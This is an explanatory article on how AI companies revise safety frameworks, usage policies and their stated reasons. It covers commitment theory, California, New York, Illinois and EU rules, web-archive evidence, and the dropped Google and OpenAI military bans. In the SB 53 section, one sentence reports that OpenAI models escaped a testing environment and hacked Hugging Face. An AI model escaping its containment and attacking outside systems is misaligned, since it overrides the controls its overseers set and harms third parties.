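# How AI companies' public justifications change under scrutiny

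## What counts as a changed justification

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok) have all published statements of purpose, rules on what customers may do with their models, plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and explanations of particular decisions. They also revise these texts, sometimes after a newspaper story, a lawsuit or a protest by their own staff. The companies announce some revisions, but people discover others only by comparing the page with an old copy.

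A *commitment* is a public statement that a company will or will not do something, specific enough that a reader could recognise a breach. "We care about safety" is too vague to count. A *stated rationale* is the reason a company gives in public for a policy or decision, or for a change to either. A *revision* is any change to the text of a commitment, policy or rationale, in either direction. An *unannounced edit* is a revision that the company neither announces publicly nor records in its own list of changes. *Scrutiny* is outside pressure from the press, staff, courts, regulators or users, whether it comes before or after a revision.

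Revising a safety policy is not a bad sign in itself. AI models change a great deal within a year, and a policy left unchanged since 2023 would probably list the wrong dangers and prescribe tests that every new model trivially passes or fails. The lack of changes might also mean that nobody at the company was reading the policy. An outsider therefore learns very little from the fact that a company revised its policy, and more from what it changed and the reason it gave.

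### Practice, promise and reason

A company can change its actions, its promises or its stated reasons without changing the other two. For example, the fictional developer Fernhill writes on its website: "We test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before we release it, because nobody can recall a released model."

Fernhill changes its practice when it ships two models without running the tests during a busy spring. The page stays the same, so anyone who studied only the page would miss the change.

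Fernhill changes its promise when it replaces "every model" with "every major model", even though its staff still test every model. The new wording is weaker, but it has not yet made anyone less safe.

In a change of reason, Fernhill keeps the rule and the tests but now ends the sentence with "because our customers expect it". This may not be the most harmless of the three changes, although it looks that way, because the reason for a rule indicates when the rule would lapse. The original rule should last for as long as nobody can recall a released model, while the new one should last only until customers stop expecting it.

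Revisions to Fernhill's sentence could take several forms.

| Kind of change | What Fernhill does |
|---|---|
| Strengthening | Adds that an outside laboratory will repeat the tests |
| Weakening | Changes "we test" to "we aim to test" |
| Narrowing by definition | Keeps "every model", but adds a glossary under which an updated model is not a new "model" |
| Reinterpretation without any edit | Leaves the page alone and tells a journalist that "release" never covered access for business customers |
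| Deletion | Removes the sentence |
| Replacement of the reason | Keeps the rule and swaps what follows "because" |

Reinterpretation is not strictly a revision, because the wording stays the same, but it can have the same effect, and comparing texts will not reveal it. The evidence is usually in a spokesperson's email or deep inside a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Narrowing is also easy to miss, because the sentence that everyone quotes does not change. Real edits do not always fit one category in the table. A company can add a better test and at the same time drop its promise to wait for the result, in which case neither "stronger" nor "weaker" describes the change well.

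Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, similarly sorts companies' failures into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. Evading a rule is close to reinterpreting it, while ignoring a rule means changing practice without changing the text.

### When a promise carries information

Suppose an outsider has only Fernhill's page to go on. How far to believe it depends partly on what Fernhill gave up to publish the page and what it would lose by abandoning it. If Fernhill gave up nothing and would lose nothing, economists call the statement *cheap talk*.

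Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can convey information, and worked out how much. In their model, a sender who knows the truth sends a message to a receiver who does not. The receiver then picks an action that affects them both, and the message matters only through its influence on that action. In their main example, the truth is a number *t*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to *t*, the sender wants *t + b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they wanted. For an AI company, *t* can stand for how safe a model is, the action for how much trust a regulator extends, and *b* for the extra trust the company would like.

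Exact reports cannot be credible here. If the regulator believed precise figures, the company would add *b* to each of them, and the regulator would learn to discount them. Coarse categories can be credible, because the company could then overstate only by jumping a whole category, which overshoots even what it wants. The largest number of categories, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 0.1 that allows two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one category is left, and the message carries no information. So vague wording in a company's policy may be about as precise as a reader could believe, rather than sloppy.

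Breaking a published promise usually has some consequences, because people take jobs on the strength of it and reporters quote it back. But a promise becomes a *credible commitment*, one that others can rely on, only when whoever made it can't break it or would lose a lot by doing so. Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 on paying more than $16,000, the seller has to take the limit seriously, because any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is valuable for the same reason, since others could not rely on its promises if nobody could sue it.

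Without such a device, even an honest company may drift. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) calls this problem *time inconsistency* and illustrates it with a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build anyway, correctly expecting that flood defences will be the best policy once the houses are there. The government may have meant what it said, and it has learned nothing new about the flood risk, but its best policy changed because other people acted. Similarly, a company can easily mean a promise to halt work on a dangerous model when it makes the promise years ahead, but keeping it is much harder once the company has spent the money and a rival is about to release something similar. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a line that Gallagher quotes, that such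 policies on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

"The field moves fast" is a good reason to revise a commitment when the company has learned something, for instance that a test does not measure what its designers hoped. It is a poor reason when the company has learned nothing new and the promise has merely become harder to keep. Outsiders may be unable to tell these cases apart, and both are often true of the same decision.

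A company may also leave its promise unchanged but stop acting on it, or never start. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. When the formal rules conflict with the daily work, organisations tend to keep the rules, work differently in practice, and avoid close inspection of the gap. Sociologists call this *decoupling*. It need not involve any plan to deceive, because the people who write a policy may hardly ever meet the people who ship the product.

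When someone notices the gap, the company has to explain itself. William Benoit's *Accounts, Excuses, and Apologies* (1995) groups the explanations people and organisations give into five strategies. If a reporter found out about Fernhill's skipped tests, Fernhill could deny skipping them, evade responsibility ("the rule was unclear"), make the act seem less serious ("these were small models"), promise a fix, or apologise. Benoit studied how speakers repair their reputations, not whether their accounts are true, so identifying Fernhill's strategy wouldn't show whether it was being honest, since the rule may really have been unclear.

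### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Much of the argument over broken and rewritten promises concerns *safety frameworks*, which are developers' published rules for testing their models for severe risks and responding to any they find. Most frameworks rely on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The company pairs the threshold with an *if-then commitment*, a promise to have specified safeguards in place or delay the work if a model reaches the threshold.

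METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Signatories agreed that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a framework stating the level of risk they would treat as intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They made this promise publicly to governments, with no penalty for breaking it.

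By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. Nine contained capability thresholds. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy, but only nine gave conditions for halting a deployment and only eight gave conditions for halting development. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six Seoul signatories with no framework at that time, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

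### The laws that made frameworks enforceable

Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California was the first to change that, with *SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a broader bill the year before, signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

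Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the company must comply with its own framework, Fernhill's two skipped tests could violate this law, even though no statute required Fernhill to run that test. The law lists ten topics that the framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the criteria for updating the framework, but the company decides how to address them.

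A separate clause covers revisions. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The law therefore requires a stated rationale, which was previously optional, for this one type of document. However, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, the law does not define "material modification", so the company decides first whether an edit qualifies. The law also sets no standard for the justification, and the 30-day limit appears to let a company work under new rules for up to a month before the public can read them.

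SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages it, and, for the large companies, about whether they follow their own framework. A false justification might well fall under this ban, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in scope. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

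Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of a breach in February 2026, told Fortune (2026) that complying with the law amounts to choosing a plan and being honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Supporters describe much the same design more favorably. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a way of producing evidence, in which companies design the safeguards because they hold most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

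In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the incident fell outside SB 53, apparently because most of the incidents that a developer must report under the law involve death or injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had opposed the law. In August, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

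New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law closely and repeats the clause on justifying changes almost word for word, but there are small but meaningful differences. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. It must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

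In July 2026, Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty and the framework requirement don't start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one voluntary way to meet them. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. This rule is stricter than California's because it isn't limited to material changes. An example framework that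 METR (2025) drafted from the Code ends with a changelog. But the main reader is the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, which receives the full text. Signatories need only publish a summary, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect.

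People disagree about whether laws of this type can hold companies to their promises. Gallagher argues that they give legal force to standards that companies write for themselves, and that nothing stops a company from weakening those standards or, as Anthropic did, writing a separate, thinner document for the law. Gallagher thinks auditors would not fix this, because a hollow standard is easy to pass, and prefers the model of financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both positions can be right about part of the problem. A law that fixed the tests in 2025 might have locked in bad ones. The law California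 passed instead gives companies more reason not to break a promise or lie about it, but still lets them withdraw one fairly easily if they explain why.

The state laws also cover only catastrophic risk. They don't require a company to publish a justification for its mission statement, its refusal to build weapons, its contracts with departing staff or its terms for ordinary users.

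## How outsiders reconstruct what a company used to say

When a company rewrites one of these texts without explaining itself, outsiders can often recover the old wording from an *archived capture*, a dated copy of the page kept by a third party. The nonprofit Internet Archive runs the best-known collection, the Wayback Machine, which is free to use. Finding an old copy is usually easier than establishing when the wording changed, whether the company announced the change, and how the company explains it.

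### From old copies to a company's answer

The researcher first chooses which pages to follow. One page is often not enough, because a company may repeat a promise in a policy, a blog post, a help page and a PDF, then edit one and forget the others. For each address, the researcher collects every dated copy available. A short script can read the Wayback Machine's index of its captures, but if the company has moved the policy to a new address, the older copies will be under the old one.

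Before comparing the copies, the researcher removes menus, cookie banners and links to recent articles, which change even when the policy doesn't. The researcher then runs a *diff*, a comparison that marks every word added, removed or altered. If Fernhill changed "We test every model" to "We test every major model", a diff would mark "major", which somebody reading two long pages could easily miss.

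Piao, Li and Woods (2025) used this method in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* to study AI companies' rules for people who report security flaws. For 48 companies, they gathered old versions of the rules from the Internet Archive and from the changelogs of bug-bounty platforms, sites where companies reward people for finding flaws. They then used a script to pick out the passages that had changed. Two companies had no archived pages, so the researchers estimated the dates from public announcements.

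After dating a change, the researcher looks for a notice of it in the company's blog, changelog and emails to users. A missing notice matters more for some companies' safety frameworks than for their mission statements. Companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to be open about changes to their approach, "including their reasons, through public updates". A signatory that silently changed the approach in its safety framework would break that promise, but nobody made a similar promise about mission statements.

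The researcher then compares the date of the change with outside events, such as lawsuits and news stories, and asks the company why it made the change. In January 2025, OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from its "economic blueprint", a set of proposals for US policy on AI. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), a spokesperson said the aim was to "streamline" the document, and pointed to other OpenAI documents, including the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Others can partly check this explanation by seeing whether OpenAI also trimmed the rest of the blueprint and whether the Model Spec addresses political bias.

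Recording the exact words and date of a company's answer is useful because companies add to their answers. In February 2026, the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk tests for an updated model. A spokesperson said the tests of an earlier model applied. When the group followed up, Gallagher recounts, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional tests.

### A flagged change that was not a change

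Software can collect and compare policies, but somebody still has to read the result. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that checks companies' policies every day, recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework between versions captured on 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to its summary, the framework "now leads with" a piece on cybersecurity, which sounds like a real shift in policy.

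The diff below the summary shows that the policy text on the page had not changed. Each version has eight sentences, and seven of them are identical. The eighth is mostly the "Keep reading" list at the end of the page, where OpenAI's website displays recent articles. An article about cyber defence, dated 10 August, had replaced one from 15 July. Eight sentences would be very short for a governance framework, so ConductAtlas was probably comparing a page that introduces the document rather than the document itself. If so, it could have missed a real rewrite.

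Two captures can date a change only to the period between them, which in this record is 21 days. Suppose that OpenAI really had weakened the framework, and that a newspaper had criticised it on 1 August. The two copies wouldn't show whether the edit came before or after the criticism. A story published before 21 July would have come before the edit, but that alone wouldn't show that it caused the edit.

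Other evidence can narrow the window. The new list includes an article dated 10 August, so unless OpenAI backdated the article, the list changed on that day or in the first minutes of the next. The log of daily checks might also help. ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* explains that the service stores a new version only when the content differs, and otherwise just logs the check. An unbroken run of no-change entries up to 10 August would reduce the window to about a day.

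A long gap between saved copies can also hide several edits. ConductAtlas' *The June Privacy Rewrite* counted four revisions to OpenAI's privacy policy between 6 and 12 June 2026. Someone comparing a May copy with a July copy would see a single change and miss anything OpenAI had added and then removed.

False alarms are common enough that a count of flagged updates means little. On 2 June 2026, ConductAtlas listed three sentences as removed from OpenAI's page on safety standards. Two were still there, word for word, including one about using feedback to make the company's AI safer. The third was mostly a notice that the reader's browser could not play a video. The old version contained this notice three times, and its removal changed how the software divided the text into sentences. In July, ConductAtlas flagged two modified sentences in an acceptable use policy but reported no material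 change in its own summary.

### Who keeps watch

ConductAtlas tracks roughly 800 documents from about 350 online platforms. It gives each captured file a *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character changes. Anthropic's Claude models help rate how much each clause matters to users, so a competitor's product helps grade OpenAI's policies. Subscriptions fund the service, and it takes no money from the platforms for coverage, but its About page lists no owner or staff. It was still active in the autumn of 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Policy Drift Analysis*, its record of OpenAI begins only in March 2026, too late to cover most of the best-known disputes.

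Open Terms Archive records the terms of online services and has a collection for generative AI. Since 11 November 2025, it has checked 56 documents from 12 services in that collection twice a day. It asks the public for donations and for help repairing documents that its software can no longer read. A laboratory at the University of Bremen uses the data in its own archive of platform policies. The server is in Bremen and the collection covers the terms for the European Union, so a reader in California may see different wording on the same day.

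Other trackers rely on people to decide what matters. The Midas Project's Watchtower publishes written analyses of both changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, so it can include cases where a company breaks or reinterprets a rule without editing it. The group's Seoul Tracker assesses, on five components, whether the companies that signed the Seoul commitments kept them. The group published the findings in a February 2025 report, which it announced in a press release (The Midas Project, 2025). The Watchtower was still covering new cases in 2026, but the Seoul Tracker may only show how companies stood in early 2025, because the group's homepage still described the Seoul deadline as having just arrived in March 2026.

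The Midas Project, a nonprofit, openly campaigns to change what AI companies do. It has relied on public donations since its founding in 2024, and most of the people in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. OpenAI has subpoenaed it, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, discussed the subpoena on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group. Anyone can check the Midas Project's quotations from a policy, but a reader who accepts them can still question its view of what the policy required.

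METR's list of safety frameworks links to each company's document and gives the dates of publication and any update, but doesn't describe what changed. In December 2025, the list showed updates for four of the twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It doesn't name a funder. METR offers to help companies that are considering a framework, and says that listing a document is not an endorsement.

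Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. It scores companies on what they do about safety, so it is more useful for checking practice than for recovering old wording. In 2025, the site replaced its scorecard, and Stein-Perlman began a second site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. A project that depends on one person's spare time can go out of date quickly, so it is worth checking a score's age before relying on it.

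A company can also change how its models behave without changing any published text. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built that repeatedly tests models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and tracks what they refuse to write about. They found evidence that it could detect policy changes the companies had not announced. However, a new pattern of refusals doesn't show what caused it, and might be an accident of training.

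### How archives fail

If an archived page contains a sentence, the company very probably published it at some point. A sentence's absence from the archive is much weaker evidence that the company never published it, because the archive may have failed to save it.

*PixelConfig* (2026), a study of the tracking code that Meta supplies to other websites, checked how often that code was missing from the Wayback Machine. It compared 1,000 popular websites and 1,000 health websites with their latest captures. Among the popular sites, the code appeared on 101 live sites but in only 50 of the captures. Among the health sites, the figures were 72 and 43. In eight of the 80 missing cases, the archived page showed an error message such as "Access Denied". Some sites may have added the code after their last capture, and code is harder to archive than plain text, so these figures can't be used to estimate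 how much policy text is missing. The archive was also much more likely to hold recent settings files for the code on popular sites than on health sites (68 per cent against 18 per cent). A small AI developer's policies may similarly be archived less completely than OpenAI's.

Some gaps in web archives occur because many pages arrive almost empty, and a script in the reader's browser then fetches the text. Much of the software the Internet Archive uses to save pages in bulk does not run scripts. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia covered its site with a protest page against a proposed US copyright law. *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (2016) describes how the archive saved Wikipedia that day but missed the protest because a script displayed it.

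When part of a page is missing from a capture, the Wayback Machine substitutes the copy nearest in time, but the page still carries a single date. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) found almost 15,000 captures of CNN.com's front page from 2015 and 2016 in which the dates of news stories and the surrounding page differed by more than two days, in some cases by as much as 90 days. In a sample of 600 captures, 45 had the same lead headline about the Democratic National Convention of July 2016, although the archive had saved some of them almost ten months apart. Captures from 2015 therefore showed news that had not happened yet. Two of the four researchers worked at the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine.

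*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) tests whether a part belongs with its page by comparing three times: when the archive saved the page, when it saved the part, and when the website last modified the part. Suppose the archive saved a page on 1 March and one of its parts on 1 June. If the website last modified the part in February, the part already existed in that form on 1 March. If the website last modified it in April, the screen shows a combination that did not exist on 1 March. If the website supplied no modification date, the researchers treat the part as probably wrong.

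The simplest way to date the wording of an archived policy is to check whether it is in the page's own file. If it is, the capture date applies to it. Anyone who expects a policy to change can also save it in advance with the Wayback Machine's "Save Page Now" feature, which opens the page in a real browser and so runs its scripts.

The people who run an archive can also alter what it holds. In January 2026, archive.today, a site unconnected to the Internet Archive, attacked a small blog by flooding it with traffic. Tom's Hardware reported that the site's operators altered saved copies of another person's blog post during the dispute that followed. English Wikipedia had used the site almost 700,000 times. Its editors agreed to stop relying on it after the tampering was discovered, according to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl,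 2026).

The Wayback Machine has also had security vulnerabilities, according to earlier research described in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019). The paper notes that some archived pages load material from the live web, which could put new content under an old date. It recommends using hashes to check that archived pages haven't changed. A hash is most useful when someone outside the archive also holds it, because an archive that can replace a page can also replace its hash. Matching copies in two independent archives are even better evidence that a page is unaltered.

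Finally, websites can refuse to let archives save them, and many more have done so since 2025. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that Reddit announced a block that year to protect its sales of content to AI companies. The New York Times followed in late 2025. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that by early 2026, 241 news sites in nine countries barred at least one of the Internet Archive's four crawlers. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that The Guardian let the crawler in but hid its articles from people browsing the Wayback Machine. By a later count, more than 340 local news outlets were restricting access.

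According to jaredwiener in *Over 340 local news outlets block Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, the publishers fear that AI companies will use the archive to collect articles for training without paying, although none had confirmed a case. The Internet Archive responds that it limits and monitors bulk access. The counts of outlets blocking the archive cover news publishers, not AI developers, so they don't suggest that OpenAI's or Google's policies have become harder to save. But the blocks may make it harder to check what AI companies once told the press under scrutiny, because a spokesperson's explanation often survives only in a news story. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) warns that journalists are losing part of what they need to check public claims.

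### Changelogs, filings, exhibits and contracts

A company's own changelog usually shows when its text changed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists nine versions with exact dates, from 1.0 (19 September 2023) to 3.4 (8 July 2026). But the company writes the description of each change and can leave out what matters most to outsiders. When OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in January 2024, it described the new text as "clearer" and "more readable". The Intercept (2024) found that the rewrite had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses.

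It is safer to use a changelog to find changes and then compare the versions directly. Fortune (2025) relied on such a comparison to report that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas its old framework had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

Other records are harder for a company to revise afterwards, but each covers only part of what it has said.

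| Record | Who controls the wording | How well it dates a change | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived capture | The company writes it and an archive keeps it | To the gap between two captures | Pages that nobody saved |
| Changelog | The company | Usually to the day | Changes the company chose not to describe |
| Tax filing | The company, answering set questions | Usually to the year | Anything the form does not ask about |
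| Court exhibit | Whoever wrote the original document | To the date on the document, if it has one | Whatever the parties did not file or the judge sealed |
| Contract | The parties who signed it | To the day of signing | Promises made outside it |

Tax filings are useful because a company submits them to a government and can't quietly replace last year's copy. WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024) reports that OpenAI's filings had stated since its founding that the public could inspect its governing documents. The filings preserved this promise, but a reporter had to request the documents before OpenAI said its policy had changed.

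Court exhibits and contracts may show what a company did or said in private while saying something else on its public page. Exhibits need careful reading, since each side files the documents that help its case. Contracts often stay confidential until somebody leaks them or sues. Archived pages can become exhibits too, but whether a court should treat one as a duplicate of the original page is an open question, according to *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*.

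## Military use: Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's ban

For several years, Google promised on its website not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses in its usage policies. Both companies have since dropped these rules and now have agreements to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google removed its promise in February 2025 and published its reasons the same day. OpenAI deleted its ban in January 2024 as part of a larger rewrite, and gave its reasons in stages after a reporter asked. OpenAI's limits on military use now depend heavily on a contract, which it signed on 27 February 2026 and agreed to amend within days.

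### Google's pledge after Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme for which Google developed AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for the company's AI, along with a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list had four entries:

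1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it.
2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Technologies for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms".
4. AI built for a purpose that goes against broadly recognised principles of international law and human rights.

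Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would "actively govern" its research and products. It also said it would keep working with militaries on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The second entry was therefore much narrower than a ban on military work. It may not have settled whether Google could build the software that prompted it, which picks out vehicles in drone footage. The main purpose of that software is to analyse images, and whether it "directly facilitates" injury depends on what the people watching the footage do next.

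Pichai's post did not mention Maven and gave no specific reason for refusing weapons work, so readers could not tell under what conditions Google would accept it. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Pichai also did not say how Google would answer for breaking the principles. The company left itself some room to change them, citing "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

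### The removal in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a new set that had no list of forbidden applications. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the removal the same day. Google left the 2018 post online and added a line at the top saying that it had updated the principles and where to find the new ones. The old list is still public, so this deletion is unusually easy to check.

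James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave reasons in *Responsible AI*, a post published that day. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as pervasive as mobile phones. They noted that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks for safe AI, which companies could now look to. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, and wrote that democracies should lead it and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

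Manyika and Hassabis never connected these reasons to the deletion. Their post does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance". A reader who had not seen the old list would learn that Google was "updating" its principles around three tenets, the first being "Bold Innovation", but not that it had withdrawn a promise.

Google kept versions of the first and fourth of the four entries. It would still weigh benefits against risks and "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It also kept a question from the body of the 2018 principles, about whether a project needs custom development or uses widely available technology. The entries on weapons and surveillance have no clear replacement. International law permits many weapons and much surveillance, so the remaining text prohibits much less.

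The general-purpose argument is probably Google's best reason. A model that can draft both school timetables and target lists has no "principal purpose", so a ban worded that way is hard to apply to it. But Google could have reworded the entry to cover particular uses, such as letting a model direct weapons on its own. The spread of common frameworks is a weaker reason. Google bases its own progress reports on a framework from the US standards agency NIST, but that framework is a method for managing risks and leaves each organisation to decide which uses to refuse.

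Competition is the most direct explanation for Google's decision. It made the pledge harder to keep, but it had little bearing on whether AI weapons had become safer or more acceptable since 2018. Human Rights Watch said at the time that the decision showed why voluntary principles were not an adequate substitute for binding law.

### Google's military agreements since then

Five months later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The news site The Intercept later sued for the paperwork under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to build prototypes and refine their models for areas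 such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

Google's Gemini models also power GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. It had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The 2018 list would probably have allowed much of what people do on such a platform, because drafting memos and searching documents isn't weapons work. Help with "autonomous systems" would at least have raised a question under its second entry.

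On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to use AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Outsiders know little about the limits in Google's agreement. OpenAI's contract has a section on oversight of the system, but none of the Google documents that The Intercept received has one. However, the government had not yet handed over Google's classified-network contract, which may explain the difference.

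Google staff protested again, with less success than in 2018. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a director resigned over the contracts in June, and EconoTimes reported the departures of two DeepMind researchers in October. Alex Turner, who also left DeepMind, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July, an account of trying to stop the deal from inside. Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that the company then quietly signed. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms.

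According to Turner, Hassabis insisted after the signing that Google's AI principles "haven't changed", although he had co-written the post announcing their revision. He may have meant that they hadn't changed since 2025, which would be true but wouldn't address the weapons pledge. Or he may have meant that Google still weighed benefits against risks, in which case he was treating the list as an illustration of the principles, although Google had presented it in 2018 as an additional promise. Turner opposed the deal, and Hassabis might describe the exchange differently.

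### OpenAI's edit of January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version barred users from harming themselves or others and kept weapons as an example, but removed "military and warfare". OpenAI presented the rewrite as clearer and did not mention the deletion.

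Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it on 12 January, two days after the edit. The Intercept had asked OpenAI in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon's interest in the technology grew, and OpenAI would not say. In January, The Intercept compared the new wording with the old, asked outside experts to review the changes, and questioned the company. The Decoder then published screenshots of both versions.

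OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember and apply, especially now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix wrote that "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped", but declined to say whether the rule covered all military use, which the old text had clearly prohibited. A wish for clarity might well explain why OpenAI rewrote a long page, but it doesn't explain why the company removed one of the plainest phrases on it.

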